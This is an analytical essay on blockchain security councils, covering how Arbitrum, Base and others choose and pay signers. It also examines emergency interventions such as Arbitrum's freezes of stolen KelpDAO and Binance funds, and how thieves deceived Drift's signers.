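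Electing half the council at a time limits how much power an attacker can gain in one election. Nine members must sign to carry out an emergency action, and four can block it by refusing. Someone who won all six seats in one election could therefore block emergency actions, but would have to win more seats at the next election to carry one out.

The March 2026 election returned four sitting members: Certora, a security company; Lewellen; an Ethereum Foundation researcher; and L2BEAT's co-founder (Arbitrum Foundation, 2026). The two newcomers were an operational security specialist and a former engineer at Offchain, the company that developed Arbitrum. The six have varied employers and plenty of expertise, but the voting system doesn't guarantee this. Delegates choose individual candidates, so the six most popular could all live in one country.

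A candidate can win a council seat with votes equal to a small share of the total token supply. Lewellen came first with 25.19 million weighted votes, according to BeInCrypto's *ArbitrumDAO Sends ARB Price Soaring With New Security Council Election* (2026). LobbyFi, a service that sells the use of other people's votes, was the DAO's largest delegate in 2025 with nearly 20 million votes, according to a comment in the Arbitrum Foundation's *DAO Discussion*.

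In the autumn 2025 election, blockful, a firm that studies the security of DAOs, bought votes from LobbyFi for 1.4 ether, worth a few thousand dollars, to show that it was possible. blockful announced the purchase within minutes in *Governance Security* and promised to give up the seat if it won. It lost because delegates who had saved some of their votes used them to push it out of the top six.

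The delegates disagreed about the stunt. Some wanted blockful to keep the seat if it won, since the firm had exposed a real weakness. DZack23, the former Offchain engineer who later won a seat, objected that a resignation would have left the council a member short or forced it to change its signers, a needless risk for a body guarding so much money. Entropy Advisors, which works for the DAO, accused blockful of creating a crisis and then offering to study it. But blockful replied that it had raised the problem privately months earlier and that its request for a grant had failed.

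The episode is only modest evidence that an outsider could buy the council. Delegates noticed the purchase because blockful announced it, and they had enough votes left to respond. A secret buyer might do better, particularly near the end of voting. Votes not cast in the first week steadily lose weight and count for nothing by the end of the third, which discourages delegates from saving them. A late buyer's votes would lose weight too, but delegates can't change votes they have already cast. After the election, blockful estimated that a guaranteed seat would cost about 30 million tokens, then worth $8.5 million. Four seats, enough to block emergency action, would cost roughly $34 million at that price, though the buyer could sell the tokens afterwards. The candidates would also have to pass the foundation's checks.

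Turnout on other council matters has also been low. According to Tally (2024), 4,172 addresses took part in the vote that raised the routine threshold, and almost all of the 188.7 million votes were in favour. The proposal needed 175.9 million votes for a quorum, so it would have failed if turnout had been 7% lower.

Frequent elections tire candidates as well as voters. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Discussion* acknowledged in 2025 that fewer people were standing, and suggested that losing candidates were tired of reapplying. In July 2026 the foundation's *Constitutional AIP* proposed two-year terms, one election a year and a lower nomination threshold of 0.1%. The foundation dropped an earlier idea of letting sitting members skip the nomination round, because delegates thought it would make re-election too easy when combined with the lower threshold. The plan passed a preliminary vote, according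 to L2BEAT's *Monthly Updates* (2026), and went to a binding vote in August.

Longer terms would slow any attempt to capture the council, because an attacker would have to wait a year between elections instead of six months. Voters would also wait longer to replace a poor member. The proposal extends current members' terms, so they have a personal interest in it. One member with delegated votes abstained for that reason, while another publicly supported the plan.

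### Appointing a council

Base, a rollup run by the American crypto exchange Coinbase, selects council members without a public election. Its documentation page *Security Council* lists 11 people and organisations as of February 2026. Coinbase is the twelfth participant, and nine must approve each upgrade. The selection criteria include technical skill, a clean record, geographic spread and "strong alignment with Base's mission and values". Candidates undergo background checks. Members serve staggered terms so they don't all leave at once.

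Appointing members prevents anyone from buying a seat on the open market. It also lets whoever makes the choice balance countries and skills, which Arbitrum's voters can't easily coordinate to do. Base's council includes signers in Japan, Brazil, Portugal, Canada and Britain. But the organisation the council is supposed to check may choose people who agree with it.

Any four participants in Base's council can block an upgrade. Coinbase has one vote, one member used to work in its legal department, and another was a core contributor to Base. Those three together would be one short of a blocking group. Five of the 11 outside signers are in the United States, which is enough to block an upgrade, and Coinbase is a sixth American participant. An American court order or sanctions rule could therefore stop the council from acting, but making it act would require three more signatures from outside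 the United States.

At least four council members are businesses built on Base: an exchange, a lender, a restaurant loyalty scheme and a photo app. Under L2BEAT's rule they count as four independent participants, and they would probably act independently in most emergencies, since they have good reason to want the network to work. But if Coinbase pressed for an upgrade that users disliked, each would have to consider its relationship with Coinbase, which runs the network it depends on.

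Elections don't remove this kind of dependence entirely. The Arbitrum Foundation pays for the council, trains new members, guides them when issues arise and calls itself the council's "de facto lead". Twelve elected members who rely on the same briefing could all make the same mistake.

### Seats for organisations

Both Base and Arbitrum give some seats to organisations. Arbitrum requires these to be established businesses with a sizeable workforce, at least a year of operation and enough money to operate for three more. A company can replace an employee who falls ill or resigns, and it has a reputation to lose. But voters then have to trust whomever the company appoints.

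Several employees could share a company's seat, and OpenZeppelin recommended that any one of them be able to sign. The same error formulas apply within the seat. If three employees each have a 10% chance of failing in either way and any one can sign, the chance that nobody can sign properly falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one signs something wrongly rises to 27%. If two of the three must sign, the chance of each error is 2.8%, compared with 10% for one person.

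Arbitrum has so far rejected both versions. The foundation objects that requiring two people to sign for one seat slows the council's response, and that a shared account could change its own keyholders at any time. A company could then hand its seat to a stranger without the 18-day wait that gives users time to withdraw. Arbitrum therefore requires one named individual to operate each company's seat and accepts the risk that this person will be unavailable. Other projects have chosen differently, mainly to make companies easier to reach during an incident.

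### Pay, removal and public names

Arbitrum pays each of its twelve council members $5,000 a month in its own token, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members*. That totals $720,000 a year. Optimism budgeted 30,000 of its OP tokens a month for each of its 13 signers and the council's lead for July 2026 to June 2027. The rate a year earlier was 8,955, according to the Optimism Security Council's *Security Council Operating Budget Seasons 8 & 9*. The change in dollar terms depends on the price of OP.

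The Optimism Foundation's *Security Council Season 7 Retroactive Funding Request* reported 19 upgrade ceremonies in six months, up from six in all of 2024, because the council had taken on five more chains. At Arbitrum the workload is lighter and less regular, and one delegate compared the pay to an insurance premium that keeps members ready for an emergency that may not come. The foundation avoids advertising the figure too much because it doesn't want candidates who are only after the money. Pay can keep members attentive, but it is unlikely to protect against a large bribe. Four members, enough to block the council, together earn $240,000 a year, while L2BEAT valued the assets on Arbitrum One at $9.7 billion as of its July 2026 update.

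Arbitrum has two ways to remove a council member before an election. Nine council members can do it together, so four who are blocking an action can also block their own removal. Token holders can also do it by vote, if at least 10% of all eligible tokens support removal and at least five-sixths of the votes cast are in favour. Blockful warned that Binance, an exchange with more than 800 million Arbitrum tokens, could use this second route on its own to remove members and disable the council. If Binance cast 800 million votes in favour, about 160 million against would be enough to save a member. More than that voted on the council's threshold in 2024, but nearly all of those voters would have to turn out again and oppose the removal.

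It is harder to decide whether members should be publicly known, because users need to know who they are to judge their independence, but thieves and kidnappers can use a public list to find targets. Base compromises by naming the organisations on its council and the countries of their signers, but not the signers themselves. L2BEAT accepts pseudonyms, which is another compromise. Arbitrum's voters elected zachxbt, a pseudonymous investigator with a long public record of tracing stolen funds. Voters can judge that work but may not know who else employs zachxbt or which country's courts have jurisdiction.

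Public lists also show that some people serve on several councils. The Arbitrum Foundation (2025) noted that zachxbt sat on a council at Polygon, another blockchain project, and that Griff Green, elected at the same time, served on the ENS council and helped control a bridge at Gnosis. Experienced people are scarce, so some overlap is probably unavoidable. Arbitrum asks each member to keep a separate signing device for this one role, which limits what a thief can do with one stolen device. A separate device doesn't help if someone coerces the member, or if two projects have an emergency at the same time.

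## What happened when emergency powers were used

Elem and Talmon's collection of 705 incidents is the fullest record of how emergency powers perform, though somebody used such a power in only a minority of them. Ten of the incidents were collapses of whole businesses or currencies, such as FTX and Terra. They cost $61.8 billion, and no pause could have prevented them. Another 94, costing $7.4 billion, were frauds, phishing and faults that nobody was in a position to stop. An emergency power might have helped in the remaining 601, and somebody used one in 130 of these.

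Those 130 cases are 22% of the 601 but account for 78% of the losses, or $7.5 billion of $9.6 billion. People are presumably more willing to intervene in a large theft, and a large theft is more likely to leave a public account of who did what. Elem and Talmon give much less detail about the other 471. Some of those projects had no emergency power, while others may have had keyholders who were asleep or couldn't agree. The study doesn't separate the two groups, so it can't show how often councils fail to act when they should. It also can't show how often they act when they shouldn't, because the collection starts from exploits, and a council that paused a healthy system after a false alarm would be unlikely to appear in it.

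### How much money the interventions saved

The 52 interventions with verified timing had these results:

| Who acted | Cases | Median time to contain | Average success score | Value protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer set | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| Governance process | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

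The slowest authorities did best on these figures. Elem and Talmon call delegated bodies the "sweet spot" because they scored higher than signer sets and can act much faster than voters. They also caution that the five governance cases are few and mixed. The details of those five cases suggest that the 87.8% figure is almost no evidence about stopping thefts.

That figure is the average of five scores, each of which seems to be the share of the money at risk that people saved. The theft from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, scores 73%, and validators there froze $162 million of the $220 million stolen, or 74%. They froze it before the vote, but Elem and Talmon count the case under governance because the vote decided what became of the money, so voters get credit for money the validators had already secured. Gnosis Chain scores 100% for a hard fork that recovered $9.4 million, which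 an earlier change to its software had frozen. The DAO also scores 100%, but the fund's own waiting period held the ether while people argued. MakerDAO scores 100% for pausing an exchange facility when USDC lost its peg to the dollar, so it did not have to act faster than a thief. The remaining case is VeChain, a blockchain whose validators blocked certain addresses after a theft in 2019, which scores 66%.

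The nine delegated cases are only a slightly better sample. Each counts for 11 percentage points of the average, so if two complete successes had been complete failures, the average would have been 32%, below that of the signer sets. The $0.88 billion may depend on even fewer cases. Elem and Talmon's examples of delegated action include Poly Network, where $611 million came back after a theft in 2021. If Poly Network is one of the nine, it accounts for more than two-thirds of the total.

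Signer sets might also score badly because of the emergencies they face. In May 2025, after an alert about an attack on Cork, a financial application, the team called in outside security experts and paused the remaining markets within about an hour. The thief had already emptied the market under attack. An elected council responding to the same alert would probably have saved no more.

The results were more uneven than the averages suggest. Interventions on a whole application or network scored 40.4% on average, but their median was only 10.0%, because a minority of very successful ones pulled up the average. Interventions on single accounts or features averaged 43.5%, with a median of 25.8%.

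The response times look better than they should because Elem and Talmon measure them from the first credible alert. Thieves took $625 million from the Ronin bridge in March 2022, and nobody detected the theft for six days. A keyholder who froze an address half an hour after the first alert would still count as fast.

Even a prompt freeze can fail. During the attack on the exchange Balancer in November 2025, Sonic Labs, which develops the Sonic blockchain, froze suspected addresses within two hours. This blocked direct transfers from those addresses, but some tokens let their owner sign a permission for another address to collect them, and the freeze didn't cover those signatures. The thief used a second, unfrozen address to take 78.5% of the funds.

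A fair test would compare each intervention with what would have happened without it, because some stolen money comes back anyway. Euler, a lending application with no emergency override, lost $197 million in March 2023 and recovered funds by negotiating with the thief. Elem and Talmon sensibly leave Euler out of their governance scores, but the case shows that a council's value is less than the total amount recovered when there is one.

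They also fit a curve to the losses and conclude that the losses follow a power law, a distribution in which a few huge events outweigh all the small ones. As confirmation, they report a p-value below 0.001 from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve. But in the usual form of the test, the p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the curve were right, so a value below 0.001 is strong evidence against the curve.

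Fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of total losses, whatever curve describes the distribution. A project choosing an emergency design should therefore care most about how that design would perform in a rare, enormous theft, and 52 cases of all sizes provide little evidence about that.

### What speed is worth

Elem and Talmon's cost formula gives a way to decide whether a faster design justifies the extra trust it demands. For a single kind of incident, it reduces to C + p × (T × D + B), or standing cost plus probability × (time × damage per minute + disruption). Suppose that a project faces a 5% chance of an attack each year and that any stop causes $5 million of disruption. A signer set would contain the attack in 30 minutes, but its existence costs users $6 million a year because they have to trust so few people. A council would take 75 minutes and has a standing cost of $2 million.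 All these figures are invented. In millions of dollars a year, the totals are:

signer set: 6 + 0.05 × (30 × D + 5) = 6.25 + 1.5 × D

council: 2 + 0.05 × (75 × D + 5) = 2.25 + 3.75 × D

The two designs cost the same when D is 4 ÷ 2.25, or about $1.8 million a minute. The signer set is cheaper than the council only if thieves drain money faster than that. Disruption doesn't affect the comparison, since both designs cause the same amount, but the probability of an attack matters a great deal. If it were 1% a year, the signer set would be worth its standing cost only above $8.9 million a minute.

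The formula also puts no limit on losses, although a contract can lose only what it holds. For the lending contract with $50 million, the signer set's 45-minute advantage saves the most if thieves would take exactly 75 minutes to empty the contract. By acting after 30 minutes, the signer set would save $30 million. At a 5% chance of attack, that is worth $1.5 million a year, much less than the extra $4 million in standing cost. On these numbers, a signer set can pay for itself only if the contract holds more than about $133 million.

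The standing costs of $6 million and $2 million are the weakest part of the calculation because they depend almost entirely on the discount applied to the project's market value, which is a guess. Elem and Talmon compute the standing cost, C, as market value × discount × (1 − s), where s is the average tone of forum posts on a scale from −1 to 1. If a project is worth $200 million and the posts are neutral, a 3% discount gives $6 million and a 1% discount gives $2 million. Tone has much less effect, since the average of +0.028 across 271 posts would reduce a $6 million cost by about $170,000.

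Elem and Talmon say the forum data validate their prediction that favourable opinion lowers the cost of an emergency power, but that effect is built into their formula, so the data can't be used to test it. The software they used also scores posts largely by their wording, so a post thanking a council for recovering stolen money may score lower because it contains the word "stolen".

Elem and Talmon call C and B "structured thinking tools" and don't expect designers to measure them precisely. Used that way, the formula is helpful, because designers have to state how fast a theft would have to be before a quick response was worth its drawbacks. The formula fits less well when a thief takes everything at once but leaves part of it in an account, because the council's deadline then depends on when the thief moves it.

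### How Arbitrum's council took the ether back

On April 18, 2026, an attacker stole 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from KelpDAO, the project that issues this ether-backed token. KelpDAO's bridge holds rsETH on Ethereum and is supposed to release it only when someone destroys the same amount on another chain. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* explains that the bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm this. The attacker got the bridge to release the tokens although nobody had destroyed any.

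The thief deposited most of the stolen tokens as collateral with Aave and borrowed more than 80,000 ether against them, leaving Aave with about $190 million of bad debt. The thief held 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, at an address on Arbitrum One. The flaw was in KelpDAO's bridge, so Arbitrum's council had nothing to repair. The council took the ether out of the thief's account by using its power to upgrade Arbitrum.

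Arbitrum has no ordinary function for that. Its inbox is a contract on Ethereum that passes transactions to the rollup, along with each sender's address. According to *Security Council Emergency Action*, the council replaced the inbox with a version that had one extra function, which could name any address as the sender. The council then used that function to send a transfer that appeared to come from the thief, moving the ether to an address ending in 0DA0, and restored the original inbox. All three steps took place in one Ethereum transaction, so nobody else could use the extra function.

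The council took the ether without needing the thief's key. This also avoided the problem Sonic had, since permissions signed by the thief are useless once the account is empty. The council said that only a further decision by Arbitrum's DAO would release the ether, but in practice it could presumably move the ether again with the same nine signatures.

Accounts differ on the date. The council's post gives 11:26 p.m. Eastern Time on April 21, while The Block reports April 20. DailyCoin's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the same time on April 20, which is almost certainly right. In Coordinated Universal Time, that was 3:26 a.m. on April 21, so the council's post seems to combine the universal date with the Eastern time.

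The council therefore acted between two and three days after the theft. One commenter on the council's post praised it for freezing the money "within hours", while another asked for a full timeline to judge whether the response was fast enough. Checking the code probably took some of that time. For the governance repair in May 2026, when no money was at risk, *Security Council Emergency Action* records about 66 hours between the first notice to the council and the completed upgrade. If the thief had moved the ether on the Sunday after the theft, the council would have been too late.

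### Praise for the freeze and requests for rules

The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* quotes Arbitrum's public statement that the council acted "with input from law enforcement as to the exploiter's identity". That input is important evidence, because the worst mistake a council can make with this power is to take an innocent person's money. But Arbitrum is asking users to trust an identification they can't check.

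Most people who replied to the council's post approved. Several thanked the members, and one said the money would have been gone before a full vote could finish. That is very likely, since the thief needed only one transaction.

The same supporters asked when the council would do this again. Arbitrum's constitution requires a security emergency for such action, but commenters could find no published criteria for taking funds from an account. They asked whether the authorities had to request the action, what safeguards would prevent abuse and how soon a vote had to follow. The code lets the council impersonate any address, not just a thief's. One commenter, Robby Greenfield, called the freeze the right decision and the outcome "unambiguously good", but stressed that the council had shown it had this power.

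Another commenter thought the case showed emergency powers working as they should, with a council acting within a narrow scope and leaving the release to the DAO. The council did touch only one account, and Arbitrum said the action affected no other users. However, the council's authority was as broad as ever, and its members chose to use it narrowly. That worked in a case with a confirmed theft and almost no sympathy for the account's owner. The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if the council might have the wrong person, or if a government wanted a critic's money frozen.

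NewsBTC raised a more basic objection, that a governance body had overridden the normal finality of funds held on a blockchain. Someone who values finality above everything else would object even if the criteria were perfect and the accused had stolen the funds. Everyone else mainly disagrees about which rules would make the power tolerable.

### The fight over the frozen ether

On April 25, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and three other companies asked Arbitrum's DAO to release the ether to help restore the backing of rsETH. Their proposal, posted on the Arbitrum Foundation's forum, would have sent it to an account that required signatures from three of its four keyholders: Aave Labs, KelpDAO, EtherFi and Certora, which also sits on Arbitrum's council. The full procedure would take about 49 days, whereas the council had taken the ether in one transaction.

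The delay was costly for people with loans on Aave. Elem and Talmon count the disruption from a stop once, however long it lasts, arguing that a three-hour pause isn't three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. That is reasonable for a few hours, but much less so when borrowers may have to wait seven weeks for money that could restore their positions.

Delegates also disagreed about who should benefit. Some wanted Aave's users on Arbitrum repaid in full before anyone else, because Arbitrum's council had secured the money and users on other chains had no council to do the same. Others preferred equal treatment, since the ether had never belonged to Arbitrum's treasury. A council member, speaking only as a delegate, asked for a quick preliminary vote but wanted the authors to explain how they would divide the losses if they recovered only part of the money.

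The proposal included an unlimited indemnity from Aave Labs for the Arbitrum Foundation, Offchain Labs and every council member. It would cover their legal costs and losses if anyone sued over the freeze or the release, except in cases of fraud or wilful misconduct. Council members had reason to want this, having just taken $71 million from someone's account. But Aave Labs stood to gain from their action. If councils come to expect such cover, they may find it easier to help victims who can afford to provide it. Delegates complained that they would also be taking a legal risk by voting, and that the indemnity didn't protect them directly.

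Their worry proved justified on May 1, when the law firm Gerstein Harrow served a restraining notice on the DAO for people with unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea and Iran. According to The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*, the firm claimed that the ether was now North Korean property and could go towards the judgments, because public reports blamed the theft on the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea.

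Aave LLC, a company that develops Aave's software, asked a federal court in New York to lift the notice. The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026) reports the company's two main arguments: a thief does not own what he steals, and nobody had proved that North Korea was responsible. If the first argument is right, the second hardly matters, because the ether would belong to the victims no matter who took it.

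ForkLog reports that the head of economics at MegaETH, another blockchain project, wrote that the council had done the DAO no favors, because creditors of North Korea had now found a large sum to seize. The creditors could reach the ether only because the council had taken it from the thief, but otherwise the thief would probably have kept it, leaving both the victims and the creditors with nothing.

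In early May, token holders backed the release with about 91% in favour in a preliminary vote that moved no money. Judge Margaret Garnett then allowed the binding vote to go ahead on May 8, on condition that the ether go to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC and remain subject to the restraining notice there. Voting would not violate the notice. According to Index.vn's *Arbitrum DAO Cleared to Move 30,766 ETH to Aave LLC*, the judge refused to lift the notice or to make the creditors post a bond of at least $300 million.

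To match the court's order, the amended proposal made one company the recipient instead of an account that needed three of four organisations to sign. L2BEAT's governance team voted in favour and argued on the Arbitrum Foundation's forum that this set no precedent of a court forcing the DAO to act, because the DAO had judged the plan to be the most reasonable one available. But the amended proposal, posted on the same forum, says that the court's order "forces a modification". The DAO could have refused to release the ether, but it couldn't lawfully have sent it to the recipient it had first approved.

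The public vote did bring close scrutiny. One delegate noticed that the transaction would send 0.05 ether less than the text promised, and others worked out that the difference would cover the transaction fee. Another supporter asked for a standing policy on assets that the council freezes, so delegates wouldn't have to improvise next time.

Voting on the amended release ran until May 28, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *26 May, 2026* (2026). The vote could decide who held the ether but not who owned it. OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave's Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026) reports that on May 13 Garnett asked both sides for further arguments on several legal questions and postponed the next hearing. Other companies had already raised more than $300 million to cover the losses, so the victims' recovery no longer depended on the frozen ether alone.

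### Sui froze first and voted before moving the money

Sui handled the Cetus theft in a different order. Its validators first refused to process transactions from two of the thief's addresses, which kept $162 million from being moved. Cetus then asked for a vote on a change to Sui's software that would recover the money, and it passed with 90.9% of the stake in favor. The recovered funds went to an account that required four of six keys to move money, with the keys shared among Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the security firm OtterSec.

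Voters on Sui therefore decided whether to take money out of someone's account. On Arbitrum, nine council members had already made that decision, and token holders voted on where to send the ether. Sui's approach gives voters more control over the most controversial step, but it also leaves the money in the thief's account for longer, protected only by the validators' refusal. Sonic's experience shows how a thief can get around such a block.

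The Sui Foundation abstained to remain neutral, which Elem and Talmon believe helped people accept the result. But it was not fully neutral, since it held keys to the account that received the money. On Arbitrum, the companies that wrote the proposal openly stood to benefit from it.

The two votes produced almost the same majority, but neither tested voters' judgment much, because few people want a thief to keep the money and returning it cost the voters nothing. A vote on freezing the account of someone who denied the theft would test their judgment more.

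People can disagree about how to label a freeze. The exchange Bybit listed VeChain among blockchains with hidden freezing powers. VeChain objected that no administrator could freeze an account alone, because its validators enforce a blocklist that its community approved by vote in 2019. A freeze by one administrator and a freeze by validators have the same effect on the account holder, but they differ in how many people must agree first and whether the community was consulted beforehand.

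### Arbitrum's second freeze

In October 2026, the council added the impersonation function again, six months after Greenfield had asked what would prevent it from doing so. Thieves had taken billions of dollars from the exchange Binance on October 29, and some of the money had reached Arbitrum One. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) dates the council's action to October 30, while CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) gives October 29. The council needed about a day at most, compared with more than two in April, probably in part because it had already used the method once.

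The council took 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens, together worth about $31 million in early November, or roughly 0.5% of the $6.3 billion stolen. As Basis Desk explains, the forced transfers also used up the next sequence numbers on the thief's account, so any transaction the thief had signed in advance with one of those numbers became invalid.

On November 5, Binance asked the DAO for the money under an arrangement much like April's. Another temporary change to the inbox would release the money, provided that the Arbitrum Foundation, Offchain Labs and the council's members received indemnities. By December 2, 160.6 million votes were in favour, above the quorum of 150 million. Voting was due to close on December 4, followed by a delay of at least 18 days before any transfer.

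A court became involved this time as well. Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order in Abu Dhabi, and on December 1 a judge there approved a six-week deadline for holders of the stolen assets to hand them over. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) lists the Arbitrum Foundation among those affected, but the foundation has no key that can move the money. An approved release could take effect in late December, well before the mid-January deadline. If token holders had voted no, only the council, with nine signatures, could have released the money in time, and its members would have had to choose between obeying the court and following the DAO's vote.

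## How councils are deceived, compromised or pressured

In March 2026, two council members at Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, signed approvals, apparently without realising that these would let thieves take control of the exchange. On April 1 the thieves used the approvals to take almost $300 million, and they don't seem to have stolen any keys. Arbitrum's council members, by contrast, knew what they were signing when they took ether out of thieves' accounts.

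### The takeover at Drift

Drift's five-member security council controlled settings such as which assets borrowers could use as collateral and how much anyone could withdraw. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), any two members could approve a change, which took effect immediately because there was no timelock.

The thieves had spent about six months getting to know people who worked on Drift. According to Drift's post-mortem, summarised in The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* (2026), people from a supposed trading firm introduced themselves at a conference, met Drift contributors again at events in several countries and discussed trading strategies with them online for months. The firm also deposited $1 million of its own money. Michael Barnhart, an expert on North Korean hacking, told The Record that two of the firm's three representatives probably didn't know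 what they were part of, which must have made them convincing. Drift suspects that the firm used this trust to get malicious software onto contributors' devices. In June, Drift (2026) announced that Mandiant, a security company it had hired, had attributed the theft to a North Korean group.

By March 23, two council members had apparently signed approvals that the thieves could use later. A change of council member on March 27 happened to cancel those approvals, but by March 30 the thieves had enough approvals from the new council. BlockSec thinks the change may have helped the thieves, because members expect administrative requests when the council changes. Range, a security company, adds that the change removed a delay on administrative actions, typically 24 to 72 hours.

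On April 1 the thieves used the approvals to make themselves Drift's administrator. They loosened the exchange's limits and took the money in about 12 minutes. By the times BlockSec and Drift (2026) give, Drift paused the exchange almost two and a half hours after the takeover. Drift said the thieves had exploited no flaw in its smart contracts, The Hacker News (2026) reports. The contracts required only two valid approvals and had received both.

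### Three weaknesses behind three thefts

Commentators blamed different weaknesses. In *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit*, c4lvin (2026) pointed to the low threshold. The security firm Cyvers, quoted by DL News, said the root problem was the same as in an earlier theft at the exchange Bybit, where signers had also unknowingly approved malicious transactions. A project can fix one of these weaknesses without fixing the other.

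Ronin had too few independent signers. Its bridge, which served players of a video game, needed five of nine keys to release money. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, held four. The game's DAO held another and had once let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. Nobody withdrew that permission when the arrangement ended, so in March 2022, hackers who broke into Sky Mavis's systems could produce all five signatures.

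In February 2025, Bybit's signers approved a transaction they could not verify. It looked like a regular transfer but handed over ownership of the whole account. According to Utila, a company that sells wallet software, hackers had tampered with the interface the signers used. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) puts the loss at nearly $1.5 billion. Adding signers would not have helped if they had all looked at the same false screen.

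A deceived signer may also be blamed. In *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, the security researcher samczsun recalls that investigators at first thought hackers had probably compromised Bybit's signers themselves. People may hesitate to join a council if a failure in someone else's software could make them suspects.

The Drift case adds a third weakness, approvals that never expire. Solana normally rejects transactions more than about two minutes old, according to Anza's *Durable Transaction Nonces*. A durable nonce removes that limit, so an approval stays valid until someone cancels it. More than a year before the Drift theft, the security firm OtterSec (2025) found that when members of a multisig can't see what they are signing, durable nonces make safe signing very hard to achieve, because an attacker could save up signatures. Without durable nonces, the thieves would have had to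 use each approval within minutes of getting it, in public view. Ronin had a similar problem, because the DAO's old permission still worked months after anyone needed it.

Raising the threshold would have helped Drift less than it would help a council whose members fail independently. If each member of such a council has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of a wrongful action is about 8% when two of five must sign and less than 1% when three must. But the thieves were telling everyone the same story, so the members' failures were unlikely to be independent, and the thieves replaced their cancelled approvals within three days. Getting a third signature might have taken them only a little longer.

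Large thefts without stolen keys have continued. Binance's *Security Incident Update* on the October 2026 theft reported no evidence of a leaked key. The initial investigation suggested that an attacker had used an engineer's laptop to get into the system and submit withdrawals. Binance is a company, not a council, but it had the same problem that guarding the keys did not control what they were used to approve.

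### Pressure that requires no hacking

Council members can be coerced as well as tricked. A court can order them to sign or forbid them to, and they may face fines or prison if they disobey. In the KelpDAO case, the restraining notice went to Arbitrum's DAO, which has thousands of voters, but an order addressed to a dozen named people would be much harder to ignore.

A high threshold makes it easier for a court, or anyone else applying pressure, to block an upgrade than to force one, as with Base's American signers. A pause that requires three of eight signatures is easier to force than to block, because pressure on three members can cause it, while preventing it takes pressure on six. A low pause threshold would therefore help a government that wanted a system stopped.

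Police requests are quicker than court orders and leave members more discretion. The law firm Crowell's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) advises companies to have lawyers who know officials able to issue freeze letters or obtain seizure orders quickly. A freeze letter is usually only a request, whereas a seizure order has legal force. After the Drift theft, about $3.4 million in USDC was frozen in transit while Drift was working with law enforcement to get a seizure warrant. A council member who receives a letter has to decide whether the police have the right account, often without seeing their evidence, as happened in the KelpDAO freeze. Even if refusing is lawful, the member may feel that it would help a thief.

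A cruder method is to threaten council members. In January 2025, kidnappers in France abducted a co-founder of Ledger, which makes signing devices, and cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom. A threshold gives some protection, because a kidnapper who needs nine signatures gains little from one hostage. It gives less if members live near each other or if only three signatures are needed.

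An employer can apply pressure without threatening anyone. A council member whose job depends on the company behind a project may sign because a manager asks, and may not see the request as pressure. At Drift, signatures from two such members would have been enough to approve an action.

Public campaigns can pressure a council by threatening its reputation. In a guide for OpenZeppelin, Lewellen warns that a council with no clear definition of an emergency could be drawn into every major theft in decentralised finance, even when its own system is unaffected. Arbitrum's council has already intervened twice over thefts that began elsewhere. Future victims can cite both cases, and members who refuse to intervene will have to explain why these victims deserve less help.

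### Should users know who the members are?

Lewellen's guide recommends publishing members' identities where appropriate, along with the address each signs from, how long they serve and how fast they should respond. Users can then check whether several members share an employer, see who approved a bad decision and try to have that person replaced.

The same information helps anyone who wants to coerce a member, including a court that needs someone to summon, and it helps impostors choose whom to befriend. After the theft, Drift said it would share the identities of its new signers only with people who need to know them. Drift also promised a council drawn from across Solana's infrastructure, security and trading businesses, but outsiders can't check this without names. Users couldn't tell if two signers worked for the same company, which would repeat Ronin's weakness.

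Keeping signers' names secret is also least effective against patient attackers. A group that spends six months with a project's staff may well learn who the signers are, and a court can order the project to name them. Secrecy helps more against a kidnapper working from a public list or a crowd looking for someone to blame. As a compromise, an outside auditor could interview the signers and publish how many share an employer or a country. Users would have to trust the auditor, but they would learn more than Drift plans to tell them.

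### Members who cannot be reached

A council can also fail because nobody answers. Lewellen's guide suggests that members commit to pausing within 30 minutes of detecting a severe attack and to reviewing proposed fixes within a set time, such as 48 hours. It recommends both scheduled drills and unannounced tests. The unannounced tests are better evidence because members can't arrange to be available. The guide also calls for a policy on travel and conferences. Council members often attend the same events, so several can be on planes at once. The Drift thieves also used conferences to meet their targets.

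In a 2023 exercise at Compound, a lending application, a team simulated a false price that put $650,000 at risk. Monitoring software detected the change, the participants took on assigned roles, and a multisig paused the affected market. The rehearsal was useful, but people who know they are in a drill are easier to assemble than people called unexpectedly at night or on a weekend.

Even a 30-minute response would have been too late at Drift, where the thieves needed only 12 minutes. The guide therefore also suggests software that pauses a system when it recognises a known kind of attack, with the council confirming the pause afterwards. This removes the wait for signers, but wrongful stops become more likely because the software may mistake unusual trading for theft.

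Drills can also make members easier to deceive with a false alarm, because members may get used to signing within minutes of a message. Good drills would sometimes include a request that members ought to refuse, and would count a refusal as a success.

### What each safeguard costs in speed

Drift announced several changes after the theft. Signers must use a dedicated device and check each transaction outside the interface where they sign it. Critical administrative changes trigger an alert when proposed and go through a timelock, and signers can't use approvals that never expire. The later plan added quarterly security sessions and encouraged people to report incidents early. Drift also required the new multisig and the timelocks to be in place before reopening.

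These changes deal with most of the weaknesses in the three thefts, but most safeguards also slow down a council that has to act in an emergency:

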